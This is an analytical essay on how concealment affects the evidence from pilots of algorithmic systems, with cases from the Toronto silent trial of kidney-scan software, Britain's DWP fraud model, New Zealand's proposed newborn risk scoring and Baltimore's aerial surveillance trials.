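# Secrecy in algorithmic pilots and what it does to their evidence

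## What a pilot is for and who may be kept from knowing about it

A pilot is a limited trial of a system on real cases, meant to inform a decision about wider use. Police forces pilot cameras and risk scores, welfare agencies pilot software that looks for fraud, and AI developers do something similar when they release a new model only to selected users. Some of these organisations announce their pilots, while others tell few people or nobody.

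In 2012 the New Orleans police began using software from the data-mining company Palantir to trace links between people and identify those most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The Verge reported in 2018 that the city council president had never heard of the arrangement, and neither had two academics who had evaluated the violence-reduction strategy that the software served. A pilot is undisclosed if its operators conceal its existence from the people affected, from elected overseers or from the public. Some kinds of concealment spoil the evidence from a pilot, some don't affect it and some improve it, and it is difficult to tell them apart.

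### What a pilot is meant to find out

Official definitions of a pilot can be thin. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, has US agencies sort their uses of AI into pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired. It describes a pilot, almost circularly, as a use deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity". In *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots, Jowell (2003) argued that a pilot should be a "test run" whose results help to shape the final policy, so there is no point in piloting something ministers have already settled. Jowell also distinguished impact pilots, which measure what a policy does, from process pilots, which try out ways of delivering it, and observed that many pilots attempt both.

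With software that scores or watches people, at least five separate questions hide behind "does it work?"

The obvious question for a pilot is whether the system changes the outcome its operators care about. Answering it requires a comparison with a group or period that the new system did not affect, which stands in for what would have happened anyway. *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), an annex to the British Treasury's evaluation manual, calls this the counterfactual. If crime falls after a police force acquires new software, the fall is little evidence that the software caused it without such a comparison.

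A system that helps on average may still harm some people, so a pilot also has to find out whom. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) calls for samples large enough to measure effects on important subgroups, but acknowledges that this is hard early on, when few people have encountered the system. A pilot also has to find out how staff use the system. A risk score usually goes to an official who decides what to do about it, and that official may defer to it too readily or never look at it. The UK Government also treats the attitudes of people outside the organisation as part of what determines whether a system achieves its purpose. Finally, a good result from one keen office with extra training may not be repeated in a national roll-out.

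An invented case in the same guidance shows how easily these questions are confused. A department gives some of its grant officers, chosen at random, software that flags suspicious applications. Each group of officers assesses about 20,000 applications. Those with the software reject 10% and those without it reject 5%, a difference of about 1,000 applications. Nobody can observe directly whether a given rejection was right, so the evaluators look at appeals. If the software were wrongly flagging many legitimate applications (false positives), more of the rejected applicants should appeal and win. The rates of appeal and of successful appeal are the same for both groups, so the evaluators conclude that the extra rejections did not harm legitimate applicants.

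That conclusion is premature, because the same share of twice as many rejections is twice as many people. If one rejection in twenty is overturned on appeal, the officers without software wrongly refused at least 50 applicants and the officers with it at least 100. The department may think catching more fraud justifies the additional wrongful refusals, but it still has to count them as a harm. The measure also relies on contestation, meaning appeals, complaints and objections by the people a decision affects, and applicants can contest only what they know about. Someone who learns of the rejection but not of the flag can dispute the decision, but will not think to explain why the software matched two photographs.

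### Whether the system caused the result, and whether it will last

Evaluators use the term "internal validity" for whether the system, rather than something else, produced the result, and "external validity" for whether the result will hold in other places, at other times and with other people.

Suppose a supermarket moves its chocolate next to the tills at one branch in the week before Easter, and chocolate sales rise. Easter alone may have caused the increase, so the trial has poor internal validity. The manager could fix this by comparing the branch with similar branches that didn't move their chocolate. Even then, if the branch is beside a school, its result may not predict sales at a branch beside an office park. This is a problem of external validity, and running the trial more carefully at that one branch won't solve it.

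Now suppose the manager puts up a sign announcing the experiment. Some customers buy chocolate out of curiosity and others avoid it because they dislike being nudged, so the sales figures reflect the sign as well as the shelves. When people change their behaviour because they know that someone is testing or watching them, the change is called reactivity, or the Hawthorne effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, brought together nineteen studies designed to detect it, eight of them randomised trials. Measurement of the effect is still incomplete. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, describe their review as the first quantitative analysis of how much video cameras cause reactivity, but it relies on people's own reports of whether they changed their behaviour.

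Hiding a trial improves internal validity by removing reactivity, but it may weaken external validity. A supermarket can keep quiet about its shelves forever, but a police force that expands a camera network across a city will eventually have to use it on people who know about it. A trial on people who did not know is weak evidence of how people will behave once they do.

### Hiding one fact from the people who could bend the result

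Blinding means withholding one specific fact from participants or staff so that it cannot influence the result. The clearest cases come from medicine, where some trials withhold the system's own output. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested software that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, the clinical team in Toronto treated its patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the software's predictions without showing them to the clinicians. In a silent test like this one, the system runs on live cases but its output affects no decision. *STEP* (2026), which describes a platform for running such tests in pathology laboratories, sensibly adds that the software must not change during the test, so that the score belongs to one known version.

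The clinicians were blinded because of how the researchers decided whether a prediction was right. Every test of this kind scores the system's output against a label, the recorded "right answer" for each case. Here the label was whether the child eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction. A surgeon who had seen the software predict an obstruction might have been more willing to operate, and the operation would then have counted as proof that the prediction was correct.

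The silent test exposed a serious fault before it could affect any child's treatment, and hiding the predictions from the clinicians did not make the measurement of accuracy any worse. On images held back from the original dataset, the software had scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the new patients it scored 0.50. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen, it flagged every kidney as obstructed, including all 387 that were not. Much of the trouble arose because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the researchers converted the new images, the score rose to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent test.

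It left other questions open. Clinicians who never see a prediction cannot show whether they would use it well. The researchers also could not learn what families thought from the ultrasound images, so they sent out a questionnaire, which showed a gap in patients' understanding of how the software would be used in their care. Few teams do this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. They overwhelmingly reported technical accuracy scores and included much less about the people who would use the output or be affected by it.

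Outside assessors can work blind too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends comparing a changed system with the version it would replace, using independent assessors who do not know which system they are judging. This can make their judgments fairer. The academics in New Orleans, however, did not know that a system existed at all, and assessors in that position may credit its effects to something else.

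### Four groups who may not know

Who is kept from knowing about a pilot therefore matters as much as how much is hidden from them. Four groups can each contribute something different to a pilot, and hiding it from each group puts different evidence at risk.

| Who does not know | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|
| People whom the system scores or watches | Corrections to wrong labels, appeals and complaints, and any sign of whether they accept the system |
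| Staff who would use the output | How staff act on it, including whether they trust it too much or ignore it |
| Independent evaluators and elected overseers | A sound comparison, and an outside check on what the operator reports |
| The general public | How people will behave, and what they will tolerate, once the system is common knowledge |

Withholding the system's output from staff is harmless, and can even help, if the pilot tests only accuracy. It becomes a defect when the operator makes claims about what the system does for daily work. Keeping evaluators unaware of the pilot has no similar benefit. Jowell wanted pilots to be free of pressure to deliver good news, and asked the ministers and officials closest to a policy to consider distancing themselves from decisions about a pilot's methods and the publication of its findings. Someone else then has to make those decisions, and that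 person needs to know the pilot exists.

A trial in Canada shows that different groups can know different amounts about a pilot. In December 2025, up to 50 Edmonton police officers began wearing body cameras that compared faces with a police database, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). In what the force called "Silent Mode", the officers received no alerts, and specially trained colleagues checked the possible matches afterwards. The force announced these arrangements publicly and put off considering how the cameras might affect day-to-day policing until after the test. So the public knew about the trial, and the officers knew about everything except the matches. It is harder to judge what the people on camera knew, since passers-by could not learn from a press release that software had just scanned their faces.

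Alberta's information and privacy commissioner received the Edmonton police's privacy assessment on the day the police and the camera maker announced the programme, Sentinel Colorado reported. The commissioner said the police needed her approval before they began, and they replied that a trial did not require it, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Whoever is right about the law, an overseer who hears of a trial as it starts has little chance to improve its design.

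American federal rules also give the groups unequal protection. A memorandum from OMB requires agencies to follow minimum practices, such as testing before deployment and assessing likely effects, for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It exempts pilots if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and the certifications are tracked centrally. Agencies must also list their pilots in an inventory and post a public version, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies need not. Individuals get notice and a choice about taking part only "when possible", and only if they "may interact with the AI". It is far from clear whether a benefit claimant interacts with software that scores their file in a back office, so the claimant might not know about a federal pilot even though someone in government always should.

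### Hiding the pilot, its workings or its results

An organisation can also be open about one part of a pilot and silent about another. It may hide that the pilot exists, disclose the pilot but hide technical details such as the factors behind a score, or disclose the pilot and its technical details but withhold the results.

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, a study of government secrets, explains how hiding that something exists differs from hiding its details, using an example from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what anyone said, the secret is shallow, and she can ask about it or complain. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she has no reason to ask. Deep secrets can be well meant, as with a surprise birthday party. A police force that announces a camera trial but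 withholds the software's settings keeps a shallow secret. Journalists and councillors know what to demand, and an evaluator bound to confidentiality could examine the settings without publishing them. Nobody can arrange such a review for a pilot whose existence is secret.

Withholding results causes harm later. Even if the comparison was sound and the people affected had every chance to object, outsiders see only what the operator chooses to release. Jowell wanted departments to make both results and methods freely available, but warned that interim findings can mislead. Voisey and colleagues want teams to make progress visible to the public as it happens. Holding a figure back until the trial ends is compatible with at least Jowell's position, and is much easier to defend than never publishing it.

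Pozen replaces the division between deep and shallow secrets with a scale. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. New Orleans is hard to place on this scale. After the programme came to light, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that it "was actually not a secret", since Palantir and city officials had occasionally spoken about it. The ACLU's writer had heard a presentation about it at a conference on big data. Council members do not generally attend such conferences, and the ACLU saw their ignorance of the programme as a reason to require police to bring new surveillance technology to elected representatives before using it.

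Pozen points out that hardly any secret looks deep if one describes it generally enough. Palantir's public descriptions of its New Orleans work were general, and The Verge found none that went into detail about forecasting which individuals would be involved in violence. Even after the publicity, it was unclear what the police had been doing. Palantir told the ACLU that the work had never involved machine learning or statistical models, and police officials described their ranked list of gang members as a spreadsheet that they had not used. The police still would not disclose the factors behind the ranking, so outsiders could not check these accounts.

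## When concealment makes a test more accurate

Secrecy kept outsiders from checking what the New Orleans police had done with Palantir's software, but in some pilots openness is the greater threat to the evidence. People may behave differently because they know about the test, fraudsters may learn what to avoid, and staff who can see a risk score may start to agree with it. An operator can guard against each of these problems by hiding some information, though seldom by hiding all of it.

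### People who know they are being tested

Suppose a welfare agency wants to know how many claimants lie about their income, and announces that new software will check every claim for the next three months. Some people who would have lied tell the truth, and others wait until the three months are over. The agency then records less fraud than it usually faces, and may decide that the software isn't worth buying.

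Nearly all the evidence on the size of such reactions comes from health research. McCambridge and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of some kind in 12 of their 19 studies. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) combines 15 later studies and reports an odds ratio of 1.41, where 1 would mean that being studied made no difference. If half of all patients would normally get vaccinated, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 59%.

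That average combines very different results from two types of study. In the six randomised trials the odds ratio was 1.08, which could easily be chance and would raise the share only to 52%. In the five observational studies it was 1.80, which would raise the share to 64%. The randomised figure is the better guide because people who agree to be observed often differ from people who refuse.

This estimate may still be too low for policing or fraud control. Berkhout and colleagues noted that direct observation produces the largest effects and that the observer's authority matters. In studies of hand hygiene, estimates range from a 6.9% fall to a 65.3% rise. Being watched by a police officer wearing a camera is more like being watched by a supervisor at the sink than like answering a questionnaire, but neither review includes a study of police or welfare surveillance.

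Berkhout and colleagues took up the subject because of a puzzling result in their own trial, which tested whether posters and pamphlets in French waiting rooms persuaded patients to have a flu vaccination. Among the 10,597 patients, uptake rose by about 3% in surgeries both with and without the posters, while it fell by 2.4% in the surrounding district. The researchers suspected that taking part in a trial had changed people's behaviour.

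If they were right, the trial gave a misleading estimate of how many people normally get vaccinated. It could still be used to evaluate the posters, because the reaction affected both groups and the difference between them was close to zero. An announced pilot can also provide a valid comparison, as long as the comparison group knows as much as everybody else and the reaction isn't so strong that it leaves no effect to detect. The case for hiding a pilot's existence is therefore strongest when the operator wants to measure how common a behaviour is, and weaker when the operator wants to compare two ways of dealing with it.

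### Disclosed rules and the people who exploit them

Reactivity can distort a pilot even if nobody knows how the system works. People who do know can also change what the system measures without changing what it is supposed to detect.

The clearest evidence comes from Colombia, where the government gave each household a poverty score and used a threshold to decide who qualified for benefits such as health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) examined how the scores were distributed around the threshold. Without tampering, about as many households should score just above the threshold as just below it. After the government released the formula to local officials, a sharp break in the distribution appeared exactly at the threshold, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. In an earlier version of the paper, Camacho and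 Conover (2010) reported direct manipulation that lowered some households' scores enough to make them eligible.

This shows that people will exploit a formula once they have it. But the officials who had it were insiders, so keeping it from the public would not have stopped them. Even before they saw the formula, some had manipulated the system by timing household interviews around elections.

Claimants can manipulate scores too. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found that households in Georgia clustered at a cut-off for welfare payments, and traced the manipulation to the households themselves. Disclosure didn't necessarily cause this gaming, since people can also learn what works from their neighbours or by trial and error.

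A fraud model is harder to exploit than a simple threshold. It may combine dozens of characteristics, and knowing them helps a fraudster only if some are easy to change. Anyone can retype a job title in seconds, but inventing five years of tax records is much harder. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) accepts that transparency increases the scope for gaming, but presents a model that accounts for how hard it is for people to alter their behaviour, as measured in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. The resulting decisions were more robust. An agency that relied on characteristics that are hard to fake could safely disclose more of them.

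None of these studies shows criminals evading a fraud model after an agency had published its features. The danger is plausible, and the Colombian case is a good reason to take it seriously. Still, an agency that keeps its model secret for this reason should be able to tell an auditor which features a fraudster could easily change.

### Keeping the score from the caseworker

Staff can distort a pilot without meaning to. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong prediction because a computer produced it. If the pilot uses staff decisions as its labels, the wrong predictions that staff accept are recorded as correct.

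Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a design that guards against this. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. According to its *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. A model estimates the risk that each request is fraudulent. The department normally pays low-risk requests on the same day, unless another fraud control picks them out, and sends high-risk ones to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or refuses payment. If the employee refuses, the department counts the model's referral as correct. The model has moved from pilot to full use, but the same design would suit a pilot.

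If the employee could see the words "high risk", they could decide to refuse a payment over an unclear tenancy agreement when they might otherwise have approved it. The department would record a correct referral, even though the model's label had prompted the refusal. This could also distort the model's later training, because the department trains it on the outcomes of past requests.

The department hides the score from employees and does not tell them that the model made the referral. It also mixes in a random sample of requests that the model considered low-risk, because employees who received only high-risk requests could infer the score from the referral itself. Employees may well suspect any request they are sent to check, but they have no official reason to suspect the high-risk ones more.

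The low-risk sample also lets the department estimate how much fraud the model missed, because employees would otherwise never examine most of the requests that the model rated low-risk.

It also provides the comparison behind the department's claim that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. The department combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests into one control group. It then divides the share of high-risk requests that employees found to be fraudulent by the corresponding share in the control group. The result for 2024–25 was 2.9, which is what the department would get if, for example, employees had confirmed fraud in 29% of high-risk requests and 10% of the control group.

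One detail of the method is puzzling. The department writes that it combines the two samples "in equal proportions", which sounds like half and half. But if half the control group were high-risk, its fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, even if employees found no fraud at all among the low-risk requests. The ratio could then never exceed 2:

fraud rate in high-risk requests ÷ (½ × high-risk rate + ½ × low-risk rate) ≤ 2

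The department probably means that it samples the same fraction of each group, say one request in fifty, so that the control group resembles requests as a whole, or it may reweight the results afterwards.

A ratio of 2.9 also doesn't show how often the model is right. Rates of 87% and 30% would produce it, but so would 2.9% and 1%, in which case employees would clear 97 of every 100 people the model flagged. The department published neither percentage. The ratio doesn't compare the model with the department's earlier practice either, which was to require every claimant to attend an appointment in person, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance.

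Hiding the score keeps the model from influencing the label, but the label can still be wrong. A refusal is an employee's judgement, and a model trained on past employees' decisions may flag the same people whom current employees wrongly suspect. This matters here because the department found that the model referred some age groups and non-UK nationals more often, without a matching rise in refusals.

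### Silent tests in hospitals

DWP employees act on the model's referrals without knowing they came from the model, whereas in a silent test, like Toronto's trial of software that reads infants' kidney scans, nobody acts on the output.

Silent tests are good at finding faults that don't show up in old data, such as the Toronto software's failure on new image files. Old datasets tend to be tidier than the data from a working hospital, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that live cases include the real mix of patients and the real variation in how staff take images. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, adds that silent tests can reveal poor calibration without influencing care. If a system is well calibrated, for instance, about 20 in every 100 patients it rates at 20% risk turn out to have the condition.

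Silent tests can also expose weaknesses in software that has a good overall score. In their second silent test, Kwong and colleagues found that the retrained Toronto software caught 97% of obstructed kidneys but also flagged 46% of those that were not obstructed. If surgeons had been acting on its results, many families would have had a false alarm.

A system's accuracy is harder to measure after it goes live. Fosset and colleagues give the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If an alarm leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the hospital's records show a high-risk patient with a good outcome. Software retrained on those records may learn that such patients are safe. A silent test avoids this because its predictions can't change anyone's treatment.

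For the same reason, a silent test can't show whether patients would live longer, or whether doctors would become so tired of false alarms that they ignored a real one. Answering those questions requires a trial in which some doctors see the output and others don't. The quality of silent tests also varies widely. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reported that there are no formal guidelines for them, and that some of the tests its researchers reviewed relied on measures of little clinical use.

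People disagree about what hospitals should tell patients. AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials*, from a medical AI research group at Harvard, argues that patients have a right to know when an experimental system informs decisions about their care. This argument doesn't apply to a silent test, which informs no decisions. American rules let an ethics board waive consent if the research poses minimal risk and does not harm participants' rights or welfare, and if obtaining consent is impracticable. But *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials*, a review of research that uses electronic medical records, argues that researchers can or should still inform people after a waiver, and perhaps let them opt out.

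There can be a scientific reason not to ask for consent. Four South Korean hospitals waived it for a live trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest. One reason given in their protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, was that the patients who agreed might not represent the rest. That is a reason not to ask patients for permission, but it isn't a reason to keep the trial secret from them. In Toronto, telling parents that software would read their infant's kidney scan would not have changed the scan, so only the clinicians had to remain unaware of the predictions.

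An opt-out could skew the sample if many people used it, though researchers could at least count them. Having the option also seems to matter to patients. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials*, a review of studies on consent, found that people tend to accept simpler forms of consent in low-risk research if they can opt out, but that notification alone raises concerns about trust. When Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families, 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Those who did not support it said they knew too little about it or feared it would replace contact with their doctor. The researchers could ask families about this without showing the surgeons any predictions.

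### Scoring newborns in New Zealand

In November 2014 New Zealand officials proposed something close to a silent test on every baby born in the country in 2015, about 60,000 children according to RNZ's *Child abuse risk study 'ethically flawed'* (2015). The Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling* explains that they would have scored each child's risk of maltreatment, then checked after two years whether the predictions had come true. They also planned to compare the high-scoring children with those health services had already identified as needing intensive help, to see whether the model found children those services had not.

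The officials did not plan to offer families extra help based on a score, because that help might have prevented the abuse and made a correct prediction look wrong. They also had a practical reason: a working group had advised that the teams who would receive these families lacked capacity and had not yet shown that they did any good.

Anne Tolley, the new minister for social development, stopped the study. She wrote on her copy of the briefing, "not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2021), in *Governing by Algorithm*, interviewed her and concluded that she had understood the plan as withholding services from children at risk, which the ministry had not intended. The Ministry of Social Development's *Predictive Modelling* confirms that families would have lost no services. It adds that an independent safety board could have required officials to step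 in, for example in cases of very high risk. The ministry describes her objection differently, as a concern about producing scores in real time and then doing nothing beyond what agencies would have done anyway.

That objection is harder to answer. Tim Dare, the ethicist who had reviewed the model for the ministry, replied that the children would have received exactly the same services as they would have without a study. He was right, but officials would have known which newborns had the highest scores. The ministry's earlier research estimated that about four in ten of the top-scoring 5% would have a confirmed finding of maltreatment by the age of ten. It is uncomfortable to hold a list of those children and wait to see what happens to them. In Toronto, by contrast, every child was already under a specialist's care, and the software's first predictions turned out to be worthless.

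On the other hand, about six in ten of those high-scoring children would have had no confirmed finding, and a visit from child protection officers can itself do harm. The ministry's dilemma will recur wherever the output concerns serious harm. The more an operator already trusts a score, the harder it is to justify not acting on it, and the less the operator has to learn from a silent test.

The study's labels were also weak. According to McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, the ministry asked two academics for a review. One of them, the statistician Nevil Pierse, pointed out that much abuse probably goes undetected. A model tested against official findings might only reproduce the biases of the agency that made them, and hiding the scores from social workers would not have reduced those biases. The other reviewer, Aron Shlonsky, called the proposal "very compelling".

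No ethics committee ruled on the matter, because the ministry withdrew its application first. The ministry instead planned a much smaller test, using eight historical cases of children whom somebody had already reported. Two groups of social workers would decide what to do in each case, and an expert panel would judge their decisions. One group would have the model's scores and some training, and the other would have neither. This test would put no child at risk, but eight old cases can't show whether the model works on new children or whether government records arrive quickly enough to be useful. The original study would have tested both.

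### Which fact, from whom, and for how long

An operator who wants secrecy for the sake of accuracy should be able to say what will be hidden, from whom and until when, and why hiding less would not work.

DWP's treatment of its employees passes this test. The department needs to hide the score and the source of the referral from them only until they have recorded a decision. Hiding only the score would conceal less, but it would fail because the source of the referral would reveal the score. None of this requires the department to hide the model from claimants, and its privacy policy tells them that it may use artificial intelligence to process their data.

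The department's secrecy towards the public is harder to defend in full. In its official record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the Department for Work and Pensions withholds the model's architecture and a description of the data used to develop it, citing an exemption in freedom of information law. Fraudsters might be able to use some of that, but the department also withholds how often it uses the model, how much training data it had, how good those data were and what agreements govern their sharing. Knowing the quantity of training data seems unlikely to help anyone obtain a fraudulent advance. This secrecy also has no obvious end date, because a list of the model's features remains useful to fraudsters for as long as the model relies on them. That makes it more important for someone outside the department to see what the public can't.

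New Zealand's ministry sought even broader secrecy. McLean reported that it wanted the ethics committee to hear its application in secret, on the grounds that advice to ministers should remain confidential. That reason has nothing to do with accuracy. The ministry could have argued that withholding individual scores would protect accuracy, because parents who knew their baby's score might avoid doctors and social workers, which would distort the records. But the committee could have discussed the study in public without revealing any scores.

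Hiding a pilot's existence is harder to justify, since it is often enough to hide only some of the details. An agency that wants to measure fraud without warning fraudsters could announce that it will run checks at some point during the year but keep the dates and places secret. Some people would still behave better all year, so the measurement would not be perfect.

Many operators, though, want their systems to improve behaviour. A police force may hope that cameras will discourage crime, and a welfare agency may hope that people who know about its checks won't try to cheat. In these cases the pilot ought to measure reactivity as part of the system's effect, which it can't do in secret.

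Suppose 100 people in a district would normally submit false claims, and new software catches 30% of false claims. In a secret pilot, it catches 30 and misses 70. If the agency announces the software and 40 people decide not to cheat, it catches 18 of the remaining 60 and misses 42. The secret pilot looks more successful because it catches more people, even though the agency loses more money to fraud. To measure deterrence, the agency could announce the software in some districts but not in others, and use random checks to estimate how much fraud remained in each.

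An announced pilot would also need to run long enough to show whether the effect of the announcement lasts. Only two of the studies that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed found an effect lasting more than six months, so a short pilot might measure alarm that soon wears off. The announcement may also deter some people who are entitled to the money, and a secret pilot would miss that effect too.

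## Comparing results with and without the system: Baltimore and New Orleans

Suppose a town installs brighter street lights to reduce car break-ins, and break-ins fall from 50 a month to 40. To find out whether the lights caused the drop, an evaluator needs to know when they came on, which streets got them, and what else changed at the time. She also needs some similar streets that kept their old lights. If the police started patrolling the brighter streets in the same month and didn't tell her, she would attribute the patrols' effect to the lights, even if she made no mistakes in her calculations.

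When a pilot is secret, outsiders may never learn its start date, and nobody outside the organisation can insist that staff record each use. Without those records, an evaluator can't separate the cases in which staff used the system from those in which they didn't. Researchers studying something else in the same city also have no reason to allow for a pilot they have never heard of. Most of these problems arose in Baltimore, where the police tried the same aerial surveillance twice, first secretly and then publicly. The last problem arose in New Orleans.

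### Baltimore's secret flights in 2016

In 2016 the Baltimore police let a company called Persistent Surveillance Systems fly a small plane over the city with cameras that photographed whole districts at once. If someone fired a gun and drove away, an analyst could trace the car through the images to where it stopped. People appeared only as dots, so identifying anyone usually meant finding the same car or person on a street camera. The Pulitzer Center reported that the mayor, the council and residents did not know the police commissioner had allowed the flights until the press exposed them.

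Even the start date is unclear. That October, the police released figures for flights between January and August (Morris, 2016, *Baltimore's All-Seeing "Eye in the Sky" Will Stay in Service*). Baltimore Fishbowl reported that a later review treated the programme as operational only from 15 June to 18 August. The earlier flights may have been trial runs, but anyone comparing crime before and after the plane arrived would have to decide whether to count the spring as "before" or "after".

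The Police Foundation, a Washington research body now called the National Policing Institute, carried out the review. It had helped to arrange private funding for the flights and received the right to review them in return. In the nine weeks the review covered, the plane made 64 flights, and police briefings on 105 cases used its images. More than half of these cases were traffic accidents or hit-and-runs. Only five were homicides and 15 were shootings.

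The Foundation found that the police had identified the responsible driver in 35 of 42 accidents, and that the images had helped advance ten investigations of murders or shootings. But the police might have identified most of those drivers without a plane, because many drivers stay at the scene of an accident. An investigation can also advance without ending in an arrest.

The Foundation relied on what it called "anecdotal information" from officers to assess the plane's value to detectives, in a passage quoted in Vice's *Report on Secret Baltimore Aerial Surveillance Concludes 'We Should Do This Again Sometime'*. The officers said that the images had saved them considerable time. They may well have been right, but a detective is likely to remember a case that the plane helped to solve better than the cases in which the analyst lost sight of the car behind trees. The Foundation described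 its work as a limited review in the National Policing Institute's *A review of the Baltimore Police Department's use of persistent surveillance* (2017), and called for a more rigorous evaluation before American police used the technology on a larger scale.

A more rigorous evaluation of the 2016 flights would have had to compare crimes that the cameras could see with similar crimes that they couldn't, which was probably impossible by then. In the Baltimore Sun article *Baltimore surveillance flight data suggest homicides, shootings were captured*, Rector matched the flight data to crime reports and found that the plane was probably overhead during at least nine homicides and 21 shootings. This was uncertain because the data recorded whether the plane was flying an "east" or a "west" pattern, but not what its cameras covered at a given moment.

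The Pulitzer Center blamed poor police record-keeping for the lack of any real study. Two years after the flights, people could identify only one of roughly 100 murder cases from the period that the images might have helped close. During the pilot, the company's founder, Ross McNutt, had admitted, "I don't have good statistical data yet", and said the company was in Baltimore partly to get some.

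With good records, the police could have learned much more about how the system worked, but they would have needed a longer trial to learn whether it helped them solve more homicides and shootings. There were only 20 briefings on these crimes, so the difference between solving 30% and 40% of cases is two cases, which could easily be luck.

### The announced flights of 2020

The police brought the planes back on 1 May 2020 for a six-month public trial, which covered murders, non-fatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. This time four outside bodies were to evaluate it, as the University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support for City's Aerial Investigation Research Program* (2020) explains. The research organisation RAND studied crime and arrests, the Policing Project at New York University audited the effects on civil rights, the University of Baltimore's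 Schaefer Center surveyed residents, and Morgan State University ran a separate evaluation. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic fund, paid for the flights and for every evaluation except Morgan State's.

The police published their own count partway through. The Daily Herald reported that they had analysed aerial images for 81 of the target crimes and provisionally closed 17 of these (21%) with an arrest, compared with 113 of the 697 crimes without aerial analysis (16%). At the lower rate, the police would have made arrests in about 13 of the 81 cases instead of 17, a difference well within the range of chance.

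The two groups also differed in when their crimes happened. Only 181 of these 778 crimes happened while a plane was flying, and planes flew only by day. So about 600 of the 697 crimes in the comparison group happened when no plane was in the air, many presumably at night, when there are fewer witnesses and street cameras capture less. A fairer comparison would use the 85 crimes that happened during flight hours but outside the area the planes covered. The neighbourhoods would still differ, because the police sent the planes where they expected the most homicides. But an evaluator could at least attempt this comparison in 2020, because the police had recorded which crimes fell within the planes' hours and coverage.

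RAND made a more careful comparison in *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small Improvements* (2021) by setting aside crimes that police solved within a day. The researchers explain that many solved crimes in Baltimore end in an arrest at the scene or soon afterwards, without any need for a plane. These cases would mostly fall in the group without aerial evidence and make that group look more successful than it should. Among the remaining crimes, police cleared cases with aerial evidence at a rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference.

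The planes provided evidence in only about 10% of the crimes they were meant to help with, so the total gain was small. RAND estimated that the programme may have helped police solve 11 extra crimes. The Pulitzer Center put the cost of the trial at $3.7 million, which works out to about $340,000 for each extra crime solved. A full fleet might have done better. The trial began with one plane, and a second joined almost two months later. According to CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program*, the first plane covered 30% of the city and the two together covered 60%. CBS also reported that a third plane launched in September, but RAND found that it never took part in the surveillance. Measuring how much surveillance the city received would require settling that disagreement, so a public trial doesn't guarantee a clear account.

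RAND was right to call these findings preliminary. Comparing cases with and without aerial evidence can't show how the planes affected the city as a whole. If detectives spent an extra 100 hours following up leads from the planes, and took those hours from robberies the planes didn't record, they might solve more of the first group of cases and fewer of the second. The gap between the groups would then grow even if the police solved no more crimes in total. The planes could also have freed detectives to work on other cases, in which case the gap would understate the benefit. Criminals who had heard about the planes might also have waited until dark. RAND planned to examine crime and arrests across the whole city and publish the results in April 2022.

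That final report seems never to have appeared, and RAND's *Evaluating Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Program* is also an interim report. The best figures from the better of Baltimore's two trials are therefore still provisional, and there is no published answer to the question that mattered most to the city, whether the planes reduced crime or increased the share of crimes solved. Baltimore had recorded 191 homicides by late July 2020, compared with 196 by the same date a year earlier, but such a small fall during a pandemic is almost no evidence about the planes' effect.

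An arrest is also an imperfect measure of success. Baltimore Magazine described a homicide case from May 2020 in which analysts followed a pickup truck from the air, lost it under trees and lost it again when one of the plane's wheels blocked the cameras. Another analyst then found the truck on street cameras, which showed part of its number plate. It is hard to say how much the plane contributed to this success. The case came to trial years later, and an evaluation that ends after a few months will miss how such cases turn out.

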